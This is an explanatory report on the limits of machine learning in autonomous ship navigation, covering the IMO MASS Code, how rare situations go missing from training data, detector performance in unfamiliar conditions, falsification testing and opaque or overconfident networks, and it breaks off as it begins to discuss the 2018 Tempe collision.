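# Machine learning in autonomous ship navigation: rare situations, unpredictable behaviour and tolerance for unexpected failure

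## How learned software navigates a ship, and what counts as failure

An autonomous navigation system can navigate a ship, under specified conditions, without human intervention. It does work that officers on the bridge otherwise do, which includes keeping a lookout, judging which vessels pose a risk of collision, choosing a course and speed, and steering. Some parts of the system are conventional software, in which a programmer has written every rule. Other parts use machine learning, where an engineer supplies examples or a goal and an algorithm derives the rules. *VerifAI*, a study that Koch, Stach and colleagues completed for Germany's maritime agency in 2022, attributes the interest in such software to busier waters and a shortage of personnel. It also notes that learned systems are difficult to approve because people cannot always follow how they reach their decisions.

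The main international text on these ships is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. The Code covers cargo ships and applies function by function, so a crewed ship can come under it if software handles collision avoidance. A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship in every case.

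### Rules and ships in late 2026

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, though that date may slip. At the May 2026 meeting that adopted the Code, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group kept its target but accepted that it might have to revisit it.

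In the meantime, governments and companies are to collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". The committee ran out of time to design this phase in May and left the job to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), a letter of invitation to member states, schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, the phase has no agreed framework. Austria and other states also asked in May for urgent performance standards for artificial intelligence in navigational and other ship equipment. The committee noted the request and invited a proposal for a non-mandatory instrument at a future session.

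Most ventures in this field still aim to assist the officers on watch. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the Korean company Avikus sells a navigation support system, which its parent company, HD Hyundai, installs as standard on new ships. In June 2026, Avikus, HD Hyundai, the shipowner Polaris and the classification society ABS (a body that checks ships against technical rules) began to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tons. The bridge would have no one on it during open-ocean passages where traffic is light. Polaris will use the ship's operating data and the time its crew needs to respond to decide where the unmanned stretch should begin and end. The project is still only a design study. Japan has gone further, running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres,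 according to the IMO.

Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, describes in *MASS Momentum* a shift of attention from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, expects crewed ships to dominate for the foreseeable future. Morgan also says the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, but these come from IMO's earlier scoping work and are not in the Code's chapter of definitions. That chapter instead has "modes of operation", in which a function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board.

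### One crossing encounter, stage by stage

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 14 knots on a clear afternoon. A small tanker appears three nautical miles away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow, heading west at 12 knots. This is an encounter, a situation in which another vessel or obstacle requires a decision about course or speed. COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires the cargo ship to give way, because when two power-driven vessels cross and risk colliding, the one with the other on its starboard side must do so.

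The first stage is sensing, which uses conventional equipment. Radar measures the tanker's range and bearing, and cameras supply images. A receiver picks up the identity, position and course that the tanker broadcasts over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which many small craft do not carry. Satellite positioning and a compass give the ship's own position and heading.

Next, the software searches each camera image for objects and labels each one. The label matters later because COLREG gives a vessel engaged in fishing, for instance, different rights from a tanker. Developers usually use a neural network for this step, a learned formula with millions of adjustable numbers, because nobody can write out by hand what a tanker looks like from every angle and in every light. Detection in radar data more often uses a conventional method, a threshold on the strength of the echo.

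Tracking combines the separate detections into one object with a position, course and speed. It usually relies on a conventional method, the Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be at the next measurement, compares that with the sensor readings, and corrects the estimate according to how reliable each source is. Some developers add a learned component to match a camera detection to the right radar echo.

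The simplest prediction method assumes that both vessels hold course and speed. Let r be the tanker's position relative to the ship and v its relative velocity. The vessels are closest after a time t = −(r·v)/|v|², when they are |r + vt| apart. With the figures above, t is a little under ten minutes and the distance is about 0.23 nautical miles (430 metres), which is too close. The cargo ship passes just ahead of the tanker's bow. Developers train learned predictors on recorded AIS tracks to improve on this straight-line method by predicting turns, such as those that ships make when they follow a channel.

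The system then has to choose a manoeuvre. A conventional program classifies the encounter (crossing, ship gives way), tries out a range of courses and speeds, discards those that break a rule or pass too close, and picks whichever of the rest scores best. A learned program can instead map the tracks directly to a new course. This is attractive partly because COLREG relies on judgement, with phrases like "good seamanship" that are hard to turn into code. In this encounter, a 40-degree turn to starboard would be enough. It takes the ship behind the tanker and widens the closest approach to about 0.9 nautical miles, ignoring the time the turn takes. It is also large enough for the tanker's crew to notice.

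Steering is the last stage and the most conventional. An autopilot compares the ordered heading with the compass heading and moves the rudder to reduce the difference.

IMO groups the stages of navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution, and allows any of the four to be autonomous while people do the rest. Learned components are most common in the early stages. The later stages generally work with whatever label and track they receive, so the formula for closest approach still gives an exact answer when the camera system has misidentified the object.

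### How the learned parts learn

Most detection networks are trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect images of the sea, and people label the objects in them, such as tankers, sailing boats and buoys. The engineers set aside some of the labelled images as a test set and use the rest as the training set. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on training images, measures how far its output is from the human labels, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then estimate how well the network will do at sea from the share of the test set it labels correctly. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble what the ship later meets.

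Reinforcement learning suits choosing a manoeuvre, because there is often no single correct answer to copy. The software acts in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. A designer might add points for progress along the route, subtract some for passing within half a mile of another vessel, and subtract many more for a collision. Over thousands of simulated encounters, the algorithm adjusts the software towards whatever behaviour gives the highest total reward. As with the images, the designer keeps some encounters out of training and uses them for testing.

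In both methods, the software ends up applying a rule that no one wrote down. If a neural network mistakes a crossing for an overtaking, there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to find, as there would be in a conventional program.

### Faults, failures and the states of a ship

In the Code, IMO defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail. A failure is the loss of the item's ability to perform its specified function. Salt water in a radar connector is a fault, and the blank radar screen that follows is a failure. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep performing a required function despite faults or errors, which a second radar provides.

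The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which one system or function can operate as its designers intended. It covers external conditions, such as wind speed and wave height, and internal ones, such as the loss of a component. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do, and it includes the design domains of all the relevant systems. The ship can remain within its envelope even when one system has left its domain.

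On the clear afternoon, the cargo ship is in normal operation, inside its envelope. Fog then comes down and visibility falls below the camera system's limit, which puts the cameras outside their design domain. If the envelope allows the ship to continue on radar at reduced speed while a remote operator watches, the ship is now in a degraded state. This still counts as normal operation under the Code because the ship has not left its envelope.

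Now the radar fails as well, and the ship can no longer stay within the envelope. It should enter a fallback state defined in advance for this case, for example by stopping and holding its position until a person takes control. If it instead carries on through the fog at full speed, it is in an unsafe state, because it is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state. A system is also in an unsafe state if it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident, even if nothing has broken.

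### A failure without a fault

When a radar stops working, the picture disappears and an alarm sounds. A technician can find the cause. Records from other ships show how many hours such a radar usually runs before it fails, so a designer can calculate how many spares the ship needs.

In a second case, on the same clear afternoon, the ship approaches a small floating marker with a red flag and a white diagonal stripe, which recreational divers in many countries put up to show that someone is underwater nearby. The camera is working, its lens is clean, and the software is the version the manufacturer released. But the network was trained on thousands of buoys and hardly any divers' flags, and it labels the object a buoy. The tracker correctly reports that the object is stationary. The manoeuvre program plots a course that passes 50 metres away, which is safe for a buoy but dangerous for a diver,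 who may surface anywhere around the flag. No alarm sounds, because no component is in an abnormal condition.

This is a failure without a fault. Nothing in the system is broken, but its output is wrong because the situation exceeds what it learned. The Code's vocabulary fits this case awkwardly, because it defines a failure as the loss of an ability, and this network never had the ability to recognise the flag. The nearest term is "systemic failure", which IMO uses for events that arise from inherent deficiencies or oversights in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions. If the developers forgot about divers when they collected their images, "systematic failure", the result of inadequate work processes, also fits.

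A gap in the training data is also a fault in a loose sense, but it is harder to find by inspection. A technician can find a corroded connector by comparing it with a sound one. Every copy of this network matches its specification, so the gap shows only when a ship encounters a diver's flag or someone thinks to test for one. Checking whether the ship is within its design domain may not reveal the gap either. If the designers defined the domain by wind, waves, visibility and geographical boundaries, the flag violates none of those limits, and the ship will register normal operation while it is in an unsafe state.

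A second copy of the same network does not protect against the network's errors. Two radars that are each out of service for one hour in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, are both out for only about one hour in a million. But two copies of a network given the same image compute the same label, so whenever one is wrong the other is wrong too, and the pair fails exactly as often as one copy alone. A second camera at another angle changes the image a little but does not fill the gap in the network's training.

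IMO asks for redundant sub-systems that keep a function going even through systemic and systematic failures. Its chapter on risk assessment also asks for mitigation layers that are mainly independent of one another. Duplicate sub-systems can meet the first request when the fault is a corroded connector. Only independent layers can help with the diver's flag, which was missing from the network's training data, because they would fail for different reasons. Such a layer could be a person looking at the camera picture or a chart that marks popular dive sites. A network from another manufacturer might also work, provided that its training data contain the missing flags.

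## Why training data miss rare situations, and how to search for them

The network that labelled a diver's flag as a buoy had learned from thousands of buoys and hardly any flags. Its developers could have added more flags if they had thought of it, but the flag is only one of many exceptional situations, meaning ones so rare or new that the training data contain few or no examples of them. Others include a drifting container, a tug towing a barge on a long cable and a whale asleep at the surface. Developers who only record what ships meet will miss some of these situations, and a short calculation shows how many.

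### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose that one kind of situation occurs in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and that a developer records 100,000 encounters, each independent of the others. On average, such a record contains one example. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%.

Now suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare encounter, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of all encounters. The record will lack about 368 of these kinds, which together make up about 0.37% of future encounters. A ship with ten encounters a day would meet a kind absent from its training data about once every four weeks, even though any particular kind would come up only once in 27 years.

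About another 368 kinds will appear in the record exactly once, and one example is rarely enough to learn from. The developer would need 10 million encounters to collect an average of 100 examples of each kind.

Ten times as much data would fill most of the gaps in this example. With a million recorded encounters, the chance of missing a given one of the 1,000 kinds falls to about 1 in 22,000. But there may be rarer kinds too, and then the extra data would help less. Suppose the sea also holds 10,000 kinds with a frequency of 1 in a million each, which add up to another 1% of encounters. The missing kinds from both groups would make up 1.27% of future encounters after 100,000 recorded encounters and 0.37% after a million, so ten times as much data would reduce the unseen share by a factor of about three and a half.

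### Estimating the share of unseen situations

This calculation needs the true frequencies, which nobody knows. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, works without them. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a record by the total number of observations, which gives an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

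For example, suppose a company logs 20,000 encounters and sorts them into kinds. If 60 kinds appear exactly once, an estimated 60/20,000, or 0.3%, of future encounters will be of a new kind.

This works because an encounter whose kind appears only once in the log would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 19,999. This is true of 60 of the 20,000 encounters. The method also agrees with the earlier calculation, in which about 368 kinds appeared once in 100,000 encounters and the unseen share was 0.37%.

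The estimate assumes that the observations are independent, which is often untrue of recordings made at sea. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, assembled 100,576 images of ships near Zhoushan, China, by keeping one frame for every one to five seconds of video. They removed images that looked very similar, but the same ship can still appear in many frames. An unusual vessel that passed the camera once might appear ten times in the data, so it would not count as a kind seen once, and the estimate would be too low.

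The estimate also depends on future conditions resembling those in the log, so a log from the Baltic gives a poor estimate for a ship about to start trading through the Singapore Strait.

Finally, the estimate depends on how people sort the encounters. If they use only broad kinds, such as "crossing" and "overtaking", no kind will appear just once and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every combination of wind, light and vessel as a separate kind, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A sensible scheme separates situations in which the ship should behave differently. A person also needs to do the sorting, or at least check it, because the network would label the diver's flag as a buoy. Even a good estimate gives only the frequency of unseen kinds, not what they are or how dangerous they are.

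### Why more data helps slowly

Training usually reduces a network's average error, which rare cases hardly affect. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2% of ordinary images and on every image of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 images. Learning the rare kind perfectly would reduce its overall error by 0.001 percentage points. Improving from 2% to 1.9% on ordinary images would reduce it about a hundred times as much. Every error counts equally in the average, even one that might sink a ship. Developers can give rare examples more weight in training, but they have to find them first.

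Many exceptional situations are also combinations of ordinary conditions. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night, 1 in 20 in heavy rain, 1 in 200 with a small unlit craft, and 1 in 20 with another vessel blocking the obvious escape to starboard. If these conditions are independent, all four coincide in 1 encounter in 160,000. Ten conditions with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. A network does not need an example of each, because what it learns from rain by day may carry over to rain at night, but developers cannot assume it will.

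Ship-tracking (AIS) receivers have recorded vast numbers of real voyages. In *Proactive Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships*, Murray and Perera (2021) proposed using these records as a substitute for a navigator's experience. Their method groups the past tracks in a region into clusters of similar behaviour, assigns each new vessel to a cluster, and predicts its path with a model trained on that cluster. In their earlier work, this approach predicted a vessel's position 30 minutes ahead with an average error of about 500 metres, 64% lower than that of a single model trained on all the tracks.

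However, the method has to place every vessel in an existing cluster, so a vessel that does something no recorded vessel has done gets the forecast for vessels that behaved normally. The records also contain few close calls, since officers usually act early enough to prevent them. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) found critical encounters so rare in maritime data that they generated their own.

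A simulator can produce as many close calls as a developer wants, but only of the kinds its makers built in. *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos, 2022) describes several studies that trained ships in simulators without wind, waves or currents. Some of these studies used only stationary obstacles. Simulators have improved since, but the one Müller and colleagues used still has no wind or waves.

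### The curse of rarity and the replies to it

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain them. The paper is about cars, but its mathematics applies to any network that learns from averages. At each training step, the algorithm calculates what changes to the network's numbers would reduce the error on each example in a batch. It then updates the network using the average of these changes, called the gradient.

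In a simplified case, each ordinary encounter pushes one adjustable number in the network up or down by one unit at random, so these pushes cancel on average. One encounter in 100,000 is critical and always pushes the number up by one unit. After 100,000 encounters, the critical case has contributed a push of one, while the random pushes typically leave a remainder of about 316 (the square root of 100,000) in one direction or the other. The total critical push grows in proportion to the number of encounters, but the remainder grows only with the square root of that number, so the critical push eventually equals the typical remainder, after ten billion encounters in this example.

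If engineers could train the model on only the critical encounters, a single example would be enough to adjust it in the right direction. Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If critical events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that uses only the critical events. For events that occur once in a million, it is at least a million times as large.

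The proof assumes that the pushes from ordinary cases cancel on average and that they are about as large as those from critical cases. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training. Once a network handles ordinary cases well, their pushes should shrink, and the critical cases should become easier to learn. The theorem therefore explains why learning about rare events starts badly, but a shipbuilder cannot use it to work out how much data a finished system needs.

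Liu and Feng also point out that the problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer system produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from. The usual methods for unbalanced data work when common cases outnumber rare ones by up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) add that a network needs records of near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what worked when a vehicle escaped. Accident reports alone would therefore make a poor training set for ships.

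Most responses to the curse of rarity try to supply the missing cases, for example by simulating them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, instead of judging only whether a car behaved correctly. This distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass, so engineers can estimate how often the measure would reach a dangerous level in ordinary traffic. The estimate is only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic, and Liu and Feng caution that many such methods handle only short scenes with a few moving objects. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, instead train a predictor of dangerous moments in several stages, with a higher share of rare events in the data at each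 stage.

Developers can also generate training images. In *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification*, Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) used generative models to produce equal numbers of pictures for each category of maritime object, in a wide range of weather. They then adapted a classifier trained on these pictures to real photographs, in which some categories and kinds of weather were scarce. Accuracy improved, particularly for the scarce ones. This method helps with categories that a developer has already listed, so it would help with divers' flags only once they were on the list.

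Artificial images can also differ from real ones in ways that matter. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of underwater object detection, criticises tests that imitate new conditions by changing an image's style, because such tests do not capture real differences in visibility, lighting, scene contents and camera use. The same objection probably applies at the surface. A filter can make a clear picture look foggy, but real fog also changes which ships are visible and how they move.

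Liu and Feng have some hope for broad pretraining, in which a network learns from a large and varied collection of images or text before it learns the task at hand. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours because they already know a great deal about the world, and a pretrained network might have a similar advantage. Recent ship detection results, described below, give this idea some support.

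Ships can also reduce the number of dangerous encounters they have. Murray and Perera suggest that a ship should predict close encounters up to 30 minutes ahead and prevent them with small changes of course or speed, before a risk of collision exists and COLREG applies. This would make the ship safer, but it would not improve how the ship handles the encounters that remain.

### Ship detectors in unfamiliar conditions

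Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in service. Liang and colleagues measured its effect on ship detectors. They trained 20 detectors on their images from Zhoushan, most of which came from a camera on one 35-metre supply vessel over three months. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A high score means a detector finds most of the ships, raises few false alarms and draws an accurate box around each ship.

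On test images from the same collection, the best detector scored 71.8. On a mixed set of 3,276 images from this collection and two others, it scored 46.3. The loss in unfamiliar waters alone is probably larger, because the mixed set includes some images from Zhoushan. Even for large ships, which should be the easiest to see, the score fell from 88.4 to 49.6. When Liang and colleagues trained the same detector on either of the other two collections, which are smaller, it scored only 31.9 and 25.4 on the mixed set.

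Bad weather did much less harm, as long as the training data included it. The same detector scored 71.9 in normal conditions, 72.9 in fog, 72.9 in low light, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain. Every detector scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although Liang and colleagues write that all of them got worse. A likely reason for the higher scores is that fog hides distant ships from the people labelling the images as well as from the detector, and an unlabelled ship does not count as missed. Liang and colleagues also removed badly blurred images, which would still occur at sea.

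Night scenes show how networks perform in less familiar conditions. Muhovič and Perš (2025), in *MULTIAQUA*, published a collection of scenes recorded with colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They report that, with suitable training, a network that has seen only daytime images can remain reliable in near-complete darkness. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report more mixed results from a competition on these data. They scored three teams on how closely the area their software marked as a moving obstacle matched the real one, with 100 as a perfect match.

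| Entry | Moving obstacles by day | Moving obstacles at night |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| Second place | 70.3 | 7.4 |
| Third place | 60.7 | 13.5 |
| Organisers' own system | 70.1 | 37.0 |

The second-placed entry was better than the organisers' system by day but almost useless at night, so anyone who chose between the two on daytime scores would have picked the wrong one. The averages over all four categories, which include water and sky, also understate the problem. The winner averaged 70.9 at night, about twice its score for moving obstacles.

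The winning entry in another contest at the same workshop used a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The software had to outline water, sky, fixed obstacles and eight types of moving or floating object, including boats, buoys and swimmers. The winner beat PanSR, a specialised maritime system, at night, in strong reflections, in rain and in fog, but scored lower overall, with 53.5 against 57.3. For the moving and floating objects alone, it scored 37.7 against 43.0, and every system missed the smallest objects most often. Pretraining seems to help with unfamiliar light and weather, but a ship's software must still detect objects as small as a swimmer who takes up only a few pixels.

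Some improvements in detection are too slow for use on a ship. In a contest on thermal images, the organisers' simple detector had an average precision of 31.4. The winning entry combined six detectors and reached 48.7, but it needed two to three minutes for each image, and a ship at 14 knots covers 0.7 nautical miles in three minutes.

Detectors can also report obstacles that do not exist. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) deals with detectors that mistake reflections in calm water for obstacles. A ship that turns away from a reflection may create a real encounter with a nearby vessel.

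None of these tests covers the case of the diver's flag, because none tries the detector on a type of object left out of its training data. In the Zhoushan images, every object has the same label, "ship". Liang and colleagues justify this partly by saying that the type of ship is not critical for avoiding collisions. That is true for simply staying clear, but right of way can depend on the type of vessel. The scores therefore measure how well detectors find familiar kinds of objects in new places and new light, while how they treat unfamiliar objects remains largely unmeasured.

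### Searching for failures with falsification

Developers can search for rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In falsification, an algorithm looks for conditions under which a system breaks a stated rule. Müller and colleagues applied falsification to a program that steers a ship using reinforcement learning, and used the failures they found as training material.

They began by writing traffic rules as formulas. They used signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. Their rule for a ship that has to give way in a crossing says, in effect:

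*At all times: if a crossing encounter has lasted 60 seconds, then the ship turns at least 20 degrees to starboard within the next 75 seconds, and it is off the collision course within the next 150 seconds.*

The formula also defines an encounter as a crossing if the other ship's position and heading fall within certain angles and if, on their present courses, the two ships would come too close within seven minutes. Ships are too close when their protected zones, each with a radius of 900 metres, overlap.

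Each part of the formula has a margin, which measures by how much the ship meets the requirement (positive) or misses it (negative). For the turn, the margin is the actual turn minus the required 20 degrees, divided by the ship's fastest rate of turn, about 0.86 degrees per second. A ship that turns 26 degrees has a margin of about +7 seconds, one that turns 14 degrees has about −7, and one that does not turn has about −23. Müller and colleagues convert distances and speeds into seconds in a similar way, so that the parts are comparable.

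Simple rules then combine the margins. If the formula requires two things, the smaller margin counts. If the ship must do something at some point within a period, the largest margin in that period counts, and if it must do something at all times, the smallest counts. The result is a single number for the whole voyage. A lower number means that the ship came closer to breaking the rule or broke it more seriously.

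Next, an optimizer chooses the other ship's accelerations and turns over 20 simulated minutes, runs the simulation with the learned program controlling the first ship, and calculates the margin. Müller and colleagues tried three methods. One of them, an evolution strategy, tests a batch of steering sequences, keeps those with the lowest margins, and draws the next batch from sequences similar to them. It stops when it finds a violation or has made 320 attempts.

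If the ships never come near each other, no encounter arises and the program satisfies the rule trivially. Müller and colleagues therefore calculate a separate number for how close the ships are to having an encounter. The optimizer first brings about an encounter and only then looks for a violation. The other ship must also obey the rules. For example, when it has the right of way in a crossing, it has to keep its course and speed. Otherwise the optimizer could cause trouble by making it ram the first ship, and the program would learn little about its own mistakes.

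In the last step, the program trains on the scenarios the optimizer has found. Each round of training adds 16 new scenarios to a pool of 1,024 and removes the oldest. The program trains on random scenarios from the pool, and the next search targets the updated program. As the program stops making one mistake, the search shifts to others.

Müller and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on random scenarios. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points, or seeds, then tested the trained versions on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the searches. The ranges below cover the three search methods.

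| Result (%) | Ordinary training | Falsification training |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rule in genuine encounters, random scenarios | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 |
| Obeyed the rule in genuine encounters, searched-for scenarios | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |
| Obeyed the rule or had no encounter, random scenarios | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75.1 | 44.3–46.7 |

The ordinary program had 95.7% compliance across all random scenarios, but most of those scenarios contained no encounter. It broke the rule in more than a fifth of genuine encounters and in almost two thirds of the searched-for ones. Müller and colleagues had tuned its settings over 90 trial runs and reused them for the other versions, so a lack of tuning effort doesn't explain these failures.

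Falsification training doubled compliance in the encounters found by the search. The comparison somewhat favours this training, because the test scenarios came from the pools on which the falsification-trained programs had trained. A new search against each finished program would have been a stricter test. But the optimizer never targeted the ordinary program, and a search aimed at its weaknesses might have pushed its score below 35.9%.

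On random scenarios, however, the share of runs in which the ship reached its goal fell from 75% to about 45%. Violations across all random scenarios fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, so in ordinary traffic the programs became slightly more compliant but much less likely to reach the goal. Müller and colleagues attribute this trade-off to larger evasive manoeuvres. The set-up may exaggerate it, because the goal was roughly ten kilometres away and a ship at the top of the normal speed range covers 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, which leaves little time for a detour. Still, a ship that gives way correctly and then fails to resume its voyage is not ready for service. In the searched-for scenarios, no version reached the goal in more than 31% of runs.

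The experiment is also much simpler than navigation at sea. It has two ships and no coast, shallows or fixed obstacles. The program receives the exact position and speed of the other ship, so there are no detection errors. The formulas cover only cases in which the program's ship must give way, and the other ship never breaks the rules, although real ships do.

Adding a third ship is difficult because the rules for two encounters can conflict. If one vessel is overtaking the program's ship while another is crossing from starboard, the first encounter requires the ship to keep its course and the second requires it to turn. Whatever the ship does, it violates one of the formulas, and the optimizer will report a failure that no program could have avoided. Müller and colleagues conclude that researchers need new formulas for several ships that a ship can always satisfy simultaneously. In practice,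 officers resolve such conflicts through good seamanship.

Falsification is therefore best suited to rare combinations of things the simulator already contains, such as an awkward angle of approach at an awkward speed, which it can find far faster than random sampling can. It cannot find the diver's flag, because this simulator does not include cameras, divers or flags.

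## Why behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict

Müller and colleagues had to run their program to find its mistakes, because nobody can identify them by inspecting the numbers in a network. People often call such software "unpredictable", which can mean three things, each requiring different precautions.

### Random, sensitive or opaque

A random program can give different outputs for the same input. Many reinforcement learning programs behave this way during training, because they try actions at random to find better ones. Before the program goes into service, engineers normally freeze the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and have the program always take the action with the highest score. The same input then gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors.

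Neural networks and conventional software can both be sensitive, meaning that they give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) summarises the COLREG rule that a ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, which is 112.5 degrees from the bow. If a faster vessel converges on the cargo ship from starboard at a bearing of 112 degrees, it is crossing and the cargo ship must give way. At 113 degrees it is overtaking, and the cargo ship must hold its course. An error of one degree in the bearing can therefore reverse the cargo ship's duty. A programmer who wrote this rule knows where the boundary is and can add a margin, but nobody knows where all the similar boundaries in a network lie.

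A network with frozen weights is always unpredictable in the sense that it is opaque. Its output for a given input is fixed, but nobody can foresee that output without running the network or, in principle, working through its millions of multiplications by hand. Engineers can foresee its behaviour only for inputs they have tried or have good reason to think are similar to those. In an unfamiliar situation, they have no good reason to assume that similarity.

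Frozen weights help accident investigators, who can replay the recorded inputs and get the same decision. In the MASS Code, the IMO asks for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. But the weights stay frozen only until the next software update. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) points out that an update's effects on the whole system are hard to predict, and that existing rules did not explicitly require new software tests after one. Under the Code, which is newer but voluntary, software should be tested throughout its life.

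### Networks that agree in the test and differ at sea

A ship that mistakes a tug and its barge for two separate vessels may steer between them and hit the towing cable. Suppose a developer trains a very simple network to recognise tows from two clues: whether the tug displays the signals for towing (x₁) and whether a barge lies close behind it (x₂). Each clue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network calculates

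score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and reports a tow if the score is above 0.5. In all the training images the cable happens to be short, so the clues are either both present or both absent. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the training images perfectly, and they fit test images from the same collection just as well.

The random starting weights determine which of these pairs training produces. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. One training run might end with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another with 0.2 and 0.8. If the ship then meets a tug with a 500-metre cable, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The first network gives a score of 0.8 and classifies the vessels as a tow, while the second gives a score of 0.2 and classifies them as two separate vessels.

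*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, can then have large effects in new conditions without changing the test score. An approver therefore cannot assume that a retrained network will behave like the one it replaces, even if the developer used the same data and got the same score.

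*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, describes a growing need for stress tests that go beyond a model's performance score. For the tug, a stress test could be a set of images with long cables. This would immediately distinguish the two networks, but someone would first have to think of testing long cables.

### Confident errors, incomplete rewards and drift

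A network usually reports a percentage with each label, and the percentage can be high when the label is wrong. The network first calculates a raw score z for every category on its list, and then converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the diver's flag gets raw scores of 6 for buoy, 1 for boat and 0 for swimmer. The buoy's share is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 99%. The formula divides 100% among the listed categories, with no share for "none of these", so the 99% means only that the image looks much more like a buoy than like a boat or a swimmer. A more unusual image can raise the figure. If a larger, brighter flag doubled all three raw scores, the buoy's share would rise to 99.995%, and an alarm set to sound at low confidence would not go off.

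In reinforcement learning, the reward may leave out something the designer wanted. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) concentrates on encounters in which the program's own ship must give way, as Müller and colleagues do. This training does not reward a program for holding its course when the other ship must give way. Suppose a ferry approaches a cargo ship steered by such a program from the cargo ship's port side. The ferry's officer correctly turns to starboard to pass behind the cargo ship. At the same moment, the program turns to port to gain distance, and the two ships turn towards each other. Under COLREG, a power-driven ship in the cargo ship's position must avoid turning to port if it can, but the reward did not include that rule.

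Small errors can also carry a ship into positions that its program's training did not cover. Suppose a program learned to follow a channel by copying officers who always stayed within 50 metres of the centre line. If it steers one degree off course for ten minutes at 14 knots, the ship ends up 75 metres from the line, and the training data contain no examples of how to return from there.

The effect can be large even when errors are rare. Suppose the program makes 100 decisions in the channel and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong as long as its position is familiar. If it recovers from each error at once, the expected number of errors is 0.1. In the worst case, one error takes the ship somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number is then 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about five. Training in a simulator exposes a program to the results of its own errors, so it can learn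 to recover, at least from the kinds that the simulator reproduces.

### The Tempe collision of 2018

An accident involving an early automated car shows how errors in one stage can disable the next. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had done.

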